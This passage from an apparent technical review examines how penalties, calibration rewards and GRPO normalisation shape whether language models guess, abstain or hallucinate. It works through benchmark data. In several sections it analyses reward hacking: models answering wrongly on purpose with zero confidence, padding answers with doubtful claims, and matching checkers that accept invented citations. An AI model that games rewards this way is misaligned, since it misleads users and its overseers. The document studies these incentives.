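| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. A very small penalty is enough to stop wild guesses. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday is right once in 365 times, so a penalty of 0.01, which sets the confidence threshold at about 1%, makes abstaining the better choice. Under the same penalty, a guess with a 20% chance of being right still beats abstaining.

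The three rewards need not be 1, 0 and −L. If they are c for a correct answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong one, the same steps give

t = (a − w)/(c − w), and L = (a − w)/(c − a).

L is thus the drop in reward from abstaining to a wrong answer, divided by the drop from a correct answer to abstaining. Adding 5 to all three rewards, or doubling them, does not change the threshold.

Doubling the rewards can still change what the policy learns, because the KL penalty pulls it back towards the model it started from. Suppose L = 1 and the starting model abstains in only 1% of its replies. With a KL weight β of 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the best policy is equally likely to answer and to abstain when its confidence is 45%, below the threshold of 50%. With β = 0.1, that point falls to 27%. A developer can move it back towards 50% by multiplying all the rewards by a large number.

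The model needs the internal estimate of p that Schulman thought models have, but it does not have to be able to state it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which Schulman co-wrote, gives some evidence that models have such an estimate. The paper introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each. When the team asked a model the same question 100 times, the answers it gave more often were also right more often. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right. However, every model overstated its confidence when asked to give it as a percentage.

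### What a ranking leaves open

For every positive L, a correct answer ranks above abstaining, and abstaining ranks above a wrong answer. A developer with L = 0.1 wants a model to answer whenever it is more than 9% sure, and a developer with L = 9 wants it to answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Both would rank the three replies in the same order, so their noiseless comparisons would be identical. This is the simplest form of Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result, and it applies to the decision Schulman wanted reinforcement learning to teach, which is when to answer and when to abstain.

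Noisy comparisons do produce a value of L, because the Bradley-Terry model turns choice rates into score gaps. Suppose, as an invented example, that annotators prefer a correct answer to an abstention 95% of the time, and an abstention to a fabrication only 60% of the time. The first gap is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the second is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Dividing the second by the first gives an L of about 0.14, and the formulas above then give a confidence threshold of about 12%. A policy trained on these scores should answer even when its guess is wrong seven times out of eight, although most annotators prefer the abstention to the fabrication.

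Raising the threshold through the same scores would require annotators to prefer abstentions to fabrications far more consistently. If they prefer the correct answer to the abstention at odds of 19 to 1, they must prefer the abstention to the fabrication at odds of 19 to the power L to 1.

| Penalty implied by the scores | Threshold | How often annotators may choose the fabrication over the abstention |
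|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12% | 40% of the time |
| 1 | 50% | 5% of the time |
| 3 | 75% | about once in 6,900 comparisons |
| 9 | 90% | about 3 times in a trillion |

No group of people is that consistent, and a single misclick would be enough to throw off the rate in the last row. L = 9 is achievable only if the first rate is lower. If annotators preferred correct answers to abstentions just 55% of the time, they would need to prefer abstentions to fabrications 86% of the time. But it would be odd to train a chatbot on the judgments of annotators who barely prefer a correct answer to "I don't know".

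The example also assumes that annotators recognise a fabrication. Suppose only half do, and they prefer the abstention 90% of the time, while the other half take the fabrication for a correct answer and prefer the abstention 5% of the time. The abstention then wins 47.5% of comparisons, so its score falls below the fabrication's, L becomes negative, and the policy earns the most reward by answering every question. Real annotators may be less attentive than this, as Cecil and Freedman's were.

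Some people also like confident answers, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers judged them more leniently. Users may want a low threshold for some questions. But if a user misses an invented citation that they would reject on learning it was invented, a company can't treat their approval of the answer as evidence that they want a low threshold. A checker that compares answers with known facts avoids this problem, but it covers only questions with known answers.

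Researchers could estimate L by asking people how much they would pay for one response over another, which doesn't rely on how consistent people are. Suppose a labeller who knows which answer is false would pay $2 to get a correct answer instead of an abstention, and $6 to get an abstention instead of the false answer. Then L = 6/2 = 3. Whitfill and Slocum's method already collects such amounts, although they did not use it to set an answer threshold.

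### Tests that reward guessing

Developers judge their models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks report the share of correct answers. This amounts to L = 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) presents a paper by Adam Kalai, then at OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and others, who argue that this scoring helps hallucination persist. They prove that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about which answer is right. Of the ten influential benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help would get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with hallucinations would get 5 or 6.

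OpenAI's main example compares two of its own models on SimpleQA.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini is more accurate than the newer model. With a penalty of L per wrong answer, it scores 24 − 75L per 100 questions, against 22 − 26L for the newer model, so the newer model scores higher at any penalty above about 0.04. Accuracy and almost every positive penalty therefore rank the two models differently, which is good evidence that accuracy leaves out something users would care about, though it doesn't show why either model behaves as it does.

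It is harder to show that accuracy-only scoring causes hallucinations. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not cause them directly, but says that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. The link is more direct when developers also train on a benchmark's questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a developer uses it for reinforcement learning with its usual scoring, a reply without the right number earns zero, whether it is a bad guess or an honest refusal. The paper also notes that the incentive to guess is stronger in multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing can still score points by picking at random.

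OpenAI's example also counts somewhat against its argument. The company released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the model answered fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, so a developer can accept a slightly lower accuracy score in exchange for far fewer errors. Scoreboard incentives may still matter a good deal to developers with less established reputations.

Scores that look as if they punish guessing may barely do so. Wei and colleagues summarised SimpleQA results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of two rates, which are the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, this comes to

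F = 2C/(N + A).

One more attempt with probability p of success changes the score to 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1), which is higher whenever p is greater than F/2. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. The threshold cannot exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models, which have the most reason to abstain. Kalai pointed out the flaw, and Wei and colleagues proposed the ternary reward as a measure without it.

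### Negative marking and stated targets

Examiners faced this problem long before language models existed. For many years the SAT, which American universities use in admissions, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A student guessing blindly gained 1 point a fifth of the time and lost a quarter of a point the rest of the time, for an average of 0. The American Mathematics Competitions reach a similar result without deductions by giving 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than leaving a blank only if the student's chance of being right is above 25%.

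These rules are a precedent only for small penalties on errors, with L at 1/4 in the SAT rule and 1/3 in the competitions. They remove the expected gain from blind guessing, but a student who can rule out one or two options still has good reason to guess. That makes sense in an examination, where nobody acts on the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may well act on the answer, so a threshold of 25% would be reckless.

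Kalai and his co-authors propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question's instructions, much as exam candidates usually know the scoring rule before they start. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The 2025 version of the paper pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%. The work has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a Georgia Tech news article of November 2026, calls the proposal "open rubrics", meaning rubrics that clearly specify how replies earn and lose points.

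Without a stated target, no single way of behaving is best. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model is 95% sure of 40 answers, 80% sure of 30 and 60% sure of 30, and it is right as often as it expects to be. The table compares three ways the model could behave.

| Target | Penalty | Score if it follows the target | Score if it always answers | Score if it answers only the 40 surest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
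| 50% | 1 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| 75% | 3 | 38 | 20 | 32 |
| 90% | 9 | 20 | −100 | 20 |

A bold model does well at the first target and terribly at the last, while a cautious one misses points it could have earned at the first. Only a model that adjusts to the target does best in every row. This is called behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check for it without asking the model for a probability, by running the same questions at several targets and seeing whether errors fall as the target rises. Stating the rule helps only if models act on it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tests whether they do, using prompts that set the penalty as high as 100 points.

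Kalai and his co-authors emphasize which tests should include penalties more than the penalty formula. Researchers had already built special tests that punish errors, but OpenAI argues that a good hallucination test has little effect beside hundreds of tests that reward guessing. It therefore wants penalties in the main scoreboards. Kalai and his co-authors name SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software, as one candidate. Penalties are easier to justify for factual questions than for software repair, because a programmer can run a failed repair, see that it fails and sometimes learn from it, while a reader given a wrong date has no such warning.

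### Who sets the penalty

L is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, and both vary with the question and the person asking. Wei and colleagues call the choice of L "somewhat arbitrary". Kalai and colleagues think it would be ideal to match the penalty to real harm, but impractical because that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They say an arbitrary confidence target is still fair if the instructions state it.

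That answer is reasonable for a test but weaker for training. Suppose half of a chatbot's questions are trivia, for which L should be 1, and half are medical, for which it should be 9. A developer who compromises on 5 sets a threshold of 83%. The model then withholds trivia answers it is 70% sure of, which would score 0.4 on average with L at 1, and gives medical answers it is 85% sure of, which score −0.5 on average with L at 9. Training with a different threshold in each prompt would let the developer or the user choose the threshold later, but someone would still have to choose it.

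The choice of penalty can change which model scores best. The next table shows scores per 100 questions for four models under three penalties, calculated from the SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published.

| | Correct | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 42.7 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 38.2 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
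| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 28.9 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 5.7 | −13.6 | −168.0 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At L = 9, the real model with the fewest correct answers scores best of the four because it declined three quarters of the questions. A model that declined every question would have beaten all four at L = 1 as well as at L = 9. The usual objection to penalties is that they can reward a model for not answering. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite language models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that a model which says "I don't know" to every question "is not very useful either".

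The ternary reward does discourage unhelpful abstention, though. A model that declines a question it is 95% sure of gives up half a point on average at L = 9, and 0.9 points at L = 1. Abstaining on every question is the best policy only for a model that is never confident enough to answer. SimpleQA makes such low confidence look more common than it is, because it includes only questions for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini is therefore a poor guide to how often it would decline everyday questions.

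The reward is still flawed because it treats all abstentions alike. Declining to name the capital of France matters much less to a user than declining to say which hospital is open, and a reply that explains where to look is better than a bare refusal. A developer could set the reward for abstaining below 0 on questions that a competent model ought to answer. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −3, lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.5 reduces the confidence at which a model should answer from 75% to 62.5%.

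Three levels also leave no room for a hedged guess. Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, an answer that contradicts the reference is wrong even if the model adds that it is not sure. A model that has 60% confidence in a guess must then either assert it or withhold it, though the most useful reply might be the guess with a warning. Rewards that grade the model's stated confidence are meant to address this.

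### Benchmarks that deduct for errors

By late 2026 several benchmarks subtracted points for wrong answers. One of the most prominent is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions, so L is 1. Models answer from memory, and the prompt says that abstaining is better than being wrong.

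At first the results were poor. Only three of the 36 models scored above 0, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained from every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, each answering 39% of the questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but ranked first, with a score of just 4.8, because it made fewer errors.

That weakness matters less now that the leading models have improved. On the current version, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1 at 68%, is still not the one with the lowest hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

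Other tests use different penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that look up documents before they answer, and gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −4 for a wrong answer. It doesn't give the products this scoring rule, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) does state the rewards in the prompt. It removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions and checks whether models abstain.

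| Test | Correct, abstain, wrong | Answer threshold | What the model is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AA-Omniscience* | 1, 0, −1 | 50% | That abstaining is better than being wrong |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | 1, 0, −4 | 80% | Nothing about the scoring |
| *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* | 4, 0, −1 | 20% | The exact rewards |

A model that answers at the ideal confidence threshold for one of these tests will seem to answer too often or too rarely on another. An answer given at 60% confidence gains 0.2 points on average under the first rule and loses 1 point under the second. A poor score may therefore reflect a different choice of threshold, and only the last test rules out that explanation, because the model is told the rewards.

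At least one general index also penalizes wrong answers, though weakly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine tests into one index, of which AA-Omniscience makes up 15%. Accuracy on that test counts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate for 5%, while the test's net score, which subtracts errors, is not used. A model that declined every question would get 5 of these 15 points. If a model gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 30%, answering one more question raises its expected score only when its confidence is above about 59%, so the incentive to hold back is slightly stronger than under the net score. The rest of the index mostly lacks this incentive. Four tests with a combined weight of 45% count only the share of tasks that a model gets right, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer.

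Some tests cancel credit instead of deducting points. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis reports outside the index, a document that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. A model that submits no document also gets no credit, so submitting a doubtful one can't lower its score, and the confidence threshold for attempting the task is 0%. The rule does discourage a model from adding a doubtful claim to a document that would pass without it.

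### Errors of unequal gravity

A single L treats a treaty misdated by a year and an invented treaty as the same mistake. The formula extends easily to several kinds of error. If a guess is right with probability p and makes an error of kind k with probability qₖ, at a penalty of Lₖ, then answering pays when

p > q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + …

Suppose a model is 90% sure of a drug dose, with a 9% chance of a harmless error (L = 1) and a 1% chance of a dangerous one (L = 100). The right-hand side is 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09, so the model should abstain. If all the possible errors were harmless, the right-hand side would be 0.10 and the model should answer. The model is 90% sure in both cases, so no single confidence threshold gives the correct decision in both.

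Two benchmarks from 2026 weigh errors separately. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests knowledge of Saudi dialect and culture, adds points for each requirement a reply meets and subtracts a separate penalty for each error. The total can fall below 0, on the reasoning that a wrong answer with added fabrications misleads people and is worse than an unhelpful one. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) scores AI systems on financial tasks and deducts varying numbers of points for hallucinated claims. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a program called Pi, ranked first before the deductions but lost 7.58 points and dropped to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. Repeated evaluations of the same system typically differed by about 0.26 points. The large deductions far exceed that variation, but the gaps between neighbouring ranks may not.

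When each claim in an answer is scored separately, the confidence threshold applies to each claim. If a true claim earns v points and a false one loses c, including a claim raises the expected score when its probability of being true is above c/(v + c). But a rubric usually gives points only for the claims on its list. Any other claim earns nothing if true and loses points if false, so the safest reply includes only the listed claims. A developer who trains on such a rubric may get fewer fabrications partly because the model leaves out true and useful details that nobody thought to list.

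Finer penalties are also harder to set, because someone has to decide how many times worse an invented treaty is than a wrong date. People may disagree about that more than about which answers are false. A right-or-wrong check with one penalty ignores how serious an error is but is much easier to apply consistently.

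## Rewards that grade the confidence a model states

A developer can have the model state how likely its answer is to be right, instead of applying one fixed penalty to every wrong answer. The reward then grades both whether the answer is right and how accurate the stated probability is. Users can decide later how much confidence is enough, so the developer doesn't have to fix one answer threshold during training.

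### Scoring a stated probability

Let q be the probability the model states, p the true chance that its answer is right, and z the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, is the squared error

(q − z)².

If a model states confidence q in its answer, the logarithmic score is −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. This score and the Brier score are both penalties, so lower is better. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.3 under the logarithmic score. At 99.9% confidence, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier score never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit.

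The average Brier score for an answer with a chance p of being right is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, because the slope of its average, (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, is zero only at q = p. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and z, a model that is 60% sure would do best by claiming to be 100% sure.

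Training requires a checker that marks answers right or wrong, but it doesn't require the value of p. Over many equally doubtful questions, the average penalty is lowest when q matches the share of them the model answers correctly.

### Rewarding accuracy as well

The leftover term, p(1 − p), is zero both when an answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect Brier score by writing nonsense and giving it a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they took a model already trained to answer correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to 0%.

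Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for being right:

reward = z − (q − z)².

The average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the model's true chance of being right and q is the confidence it states. This equals p² when the model states its true chance. Raising that chance from 50% to 70% then raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.49, so the model gains from being right more often as well as from being calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

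If the penalty is too large relative to the reward for a right answer, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose. When the Brier penalty counts double, an honest attempt scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model that is 40% sure would score −0.08 by trying and 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic penalty creates the same incentive at its ordinary size when the model is less than about 65% sure. A larger reward for being right narrows that range but never eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0.

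In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions on Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on questions of medium difficulty. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs, and in this version the team removed two paragraphs at random. The other two sets contain mathematics problems.

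| Reward | HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | DeepMath | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.5% | 39.4% | 75.5% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 41.8% | 38.0% | 74.8% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 23.2% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 6.2% | 0.0% | 69.8% |

The two rewards that can favour a wrong answer caused the damage, but only on some data. Damani and colleagues also found that the damage from the logarithmic version varied with the data. On HotpotQA, their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was less than 3 points lower than with RLCR. On an artificial task, the model saw at most five draws from a set of five options and had to guess the next one. It almost always chose the invalid answer that the prompt allowed, with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy was 0%, against 34% with RLCR. In Tan and colleagues' tests, shrinking the logarithmic penalty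 to less than a fifth of its size removed the problem, because a deliberately wrong answer could then raise the expected reward only when the model was less than about 1.3% sure.

### An average over all penalties

RLCR's reward is closely related to the penalties that set an answer threshold. Multiplying the ternary rewards for a threshold of t, which are 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), by 1 − t keeps the same threshold and gives 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer. Now suppose that a program shows the model's answer only if q exceeds t, and average the reward over every t from 0 to 1. The answer appears only when t is below q, so a right answer earns

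∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2,

and a wrong answer loses q²/2. Doubling these amounts gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which are exactly RLCR's rewards. Apart from the point for being right, this is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Training on it therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once.

Wu, Liu and colleagues derived a reward this way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), after a more direct method had failed. They had first stated a random target t in each prompt, as Kalai and his co-authors propose for tests, and applied the matching penalty. In this preliminary experiment with one 4-billion-parameter model, the trained model refused about equally often whatever the target, and too often even when the target was 0. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026)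 presents another training method meant to make models follow stated targets, so the failure may not be general.

A developer who averages over thresholds must still choose how much errors matter, because the thresholds need not count equally. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weighting with a finite total gives a reward under which a model cannot gain by misstating its confidence or by answering wrongly on purpose. If the developer averages the original rewards, without multiplying by 1 − t, high thresholds count for more. A right answer then earns q, and a wrong one earns q + log(1 − q). At 99% confidence, a wrong answer loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. If a model is really 80% sure, claiming 90% lowers its average reward about twice as much as claiming 70%, whereas RLCR penalises the two mistakes equally.

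This is one way to punish confident fabrication more heavily, as Schulman wanted, while still making the true probability the best one to state. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that were harsher on overconfidence generally made models less overconfident. The harshest one also cut accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems to 23%, from 39% when the reward graded only correctness. In theory, that reward gives the model no reason to answer worse, but a reward with the right optimum can still make that optimum hard to reach in training.

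### Calibration, accuracy and false answers

In the main RLCR experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, a third of which were missing both paragraphs needed to answer them. The model reasoned, answered, discussed what it might have got wrong, and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained a second model on correctness alone, and it stated its confidence only when tested. They repeated the comparison with 15,000 mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is calculated by sorting answers into ten bands by confidence, then averaging the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across the bands.

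| Training data and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

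Calibration improved in every row, and most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that discussion. The gain was smaller with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

A model can have low calibration error even if its stated confidence is not useful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a 90% chance of getting each of 60 right and a 20% chance for each of the other 40. It will get about 62 right. If it states 62% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use that number to pick out the wrong answers. If it states 90% and 20% where they apply, a program that withholds answers below 50% confidence cuts the wrong ones from about 38 to 6, but also withholds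 about 8 right ones.

On HotpotQA, the RLCR model falls between these cases, closer to the first. Its average Brier score was 0.21, and it would have scored 0.24 if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, it had higher confidence in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model rewarded only for correctness did no better than chance.

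Accuracy hardly changed, and researchers disagree about whether calibration rewards reduce it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and found that RLCR reduced accuracy. They prove that when a model is overconfident, and more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, the change that most improves accuracy works against the change that most improves calibration. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible policy, because Ma and colleagues consider the steps towards it. Their own method applies one reward to the words of the solution and another to the words that state the confidence. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training, beat RLCR by 4.3% on average over five benchmarks, and reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128.

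Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, separated the answer from the stated confidence more completely. Their model, Llama-3-8B, first answered a trivia question, and training then adjusted only the confidence it gave afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward was the logarithmic score, capped to keep it finite. It could not encourage the model to give bad answers on purpose, because it was not used to train the answers. On TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and the chance of giving a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. Accuracy was 63.1% before and after.

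Rewarding a model for stating accurate confidence does not by itself reduce the number of false answers. The RLCR model answered every HotpotQA question and was wrong 37.9% of the time, compared with 37.0% for the model trained on correctness alone. Users see fewer false answers only if the system withholds those with low stated confidence.

Wu and colleagues measured how much a model's ratio of right to wrong answers would improve if it withheld answers below a confidence threshold. They pooled the counts of remaining right and wrong answers over all thresholds and compared the resulting ratio with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.81 for their 4-billion-parameter model and 0.21 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose 2.2-fold for the small model and 1.2-fold for GPT-5.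 The results show that stated confidence can filter out errors, at least in mathematics. They do not show that the small model made fewer errors than GPT-5, because the measure compares each model with itself.

### A falsehood stated with low confidence

RLCR never gives a model a reason to abstain. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10% confidence. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore zero, as it is on a benchmark that counts only right answers. If the model invents a citation and states 5% confidence in it, it loses 0.0025 points.

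Whether that is acceptable depends on how the stated confidence is used. A program can reliably hide every answer below 90%, but a person may overlook the figure or copy the citation without it. Developers who want the model itself to withhold uncertain answers can reward it for abstaining. A calibrated model with confidence p earns p² on average by answering, so a reward of 0.81 for "I don't know" sets the threshold for answering at 90%, and a reward of 0.25 sets it at 50%.

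Doubling the Brier penalty also produces a threshold of 50%, so whether Tan and colleagues' failures count as failures depends on what the developer wants. Some of their models gave up and replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That is a flaw in the reward if the goal is the most right answers, but it may be the desired behaviour if the goal is fewer fabrications. The model would then have to write "Unknown" and not a plausible falsehood, and the reward does not distinguish between those two replies.

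*CalibraRL* (2026), a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, penalizes wrong answers more heavily. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, both minus a Brier penalty, so a wrong answer scores −1 even when the model states a confidence of 0. If the penalty has a weight of 1 and abstaining earns 0, a calibrated model should answer only when it is more than about 62% sure. The method also rewards abstention according to how reliably the model answers the same question in other attempts.

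### Unfamiliar questions

A model can learn how often it is right on its training questions without learning to recognise questions it can't answer. On other datasets, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21, meaning its confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. In separate attempts at the same question, it also sometimes gave two contradictory answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%. The correctness-only model was much worse, and was right only about 30% of the time on these datasets when its stated confidence was 80–90%.

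The model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on trivia also had mixed results on new subjects. Its calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions. On common-sense questions the error barely changed (0.28 before training and 0.29 after), though the model became better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. A separate classifier that used the model's internal activations matched it on trivia, but had errors of 0.21 and 0.48 on the two new datasets. Training the model itself therefore seems to transfer better, but not well enough to make a stated confidence of 90% reliable on a new subject.

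### Answers with many claims

A single confidence figure is not very informative for a long answer. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, but a reader told "60%" does not know which claim to check. According to Tan and colleagues, *LoVeC* (2025) has the model attach a confidence to each sentence of a long factual answer, and the reward applies a logarithmic score to that confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also uses a confidence for each sentence, with separate rewards for matching the model's own uncertainty and for matching the facts. Wu and colleagues highlight uncertain steps in a solution instead of deleting them, because later steps may depend on them.

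Scoring each claim separately requires choosing how to combine the scores. Suppose an answer has five claims that are each 90% likely to be true, and the model states this confidence correctly. Under RLCR's reward, each claim has an expected score of 0.81, for a total of 4.05. Adding a sixth claim that is 20% likely to be true, with its confidence also stated correctly, raises the total to 4.09 but lowers the average to 0.68. Training on the total therefore rewards padding answers with doubtful claims, while using the average favors including only the claims the model is most confident in. With a Brier or logarithmic penalty alone, every uncertain claim lowers the total, so the model may score highest by making no claims.

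A person or a program must also judge every claim, and the model learns to predict those judgements. If the checker accepts half of all invented citations, the model gets the most reward by stating 50% confidence in a citation it has invented.

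## What group-normalised training does to the size of a penalty

The effect of a penalty on a policy depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, rescales the rewards for each prompt before it updates the policy, so a penalty of 9 can have the same effect as a penalty of 1. Researchers were using GRPO in the best-documented case of a penalty going wrong, so the algorithm may have contributed to the failure.

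### From rewards to advantages

Shao and colleagues proposed GRPO in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to PPO. The policy first writes several answers to one prompt, often eight, and a checker or reward model scores each one. GRPO then calculates each answer's group-normalised advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. The last step raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule from PPO limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO also compares each reward with an expected value, but it has to train a second network to predict that value.

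If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Otherwise the advantages depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards, so doubling every reward or adding 5 to each does not change the advantages.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, the mean is −0.75L and the standard deviation is 0.433L, so L cancels from every advantage. The table compares this group with one that contains all three outcomes.

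| Group | L | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages if only the mean is subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wrong, two abstentions | 1 | abstain 1.73, wrong −0.58 | abstain 0.75, wrong −0.25 |
| Six wrong, two abstentions | 9 | abstain 1.73, wrong −0.58 | abstain 6.75, wrong −2.25 |
| One of each | 1 | correct 1.22, abstain 0, wrong −1.22 | correct 1, abstain 0, wrong −1 |
| One of each | 9 | correct 0.82, abstain 0.59, wrong −1.41 | correct 3.67, abstain 2.67, wrong −6.33 |

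In the mixed group, L still sets the ratio between the two gaps, but making the penalty nine times larger pushes the wrong answer down only 15% harder. It mostly shrinks the gap between a correct answer and an abstention, from 1.22 to 0.22.

### The threshold moves to 50%

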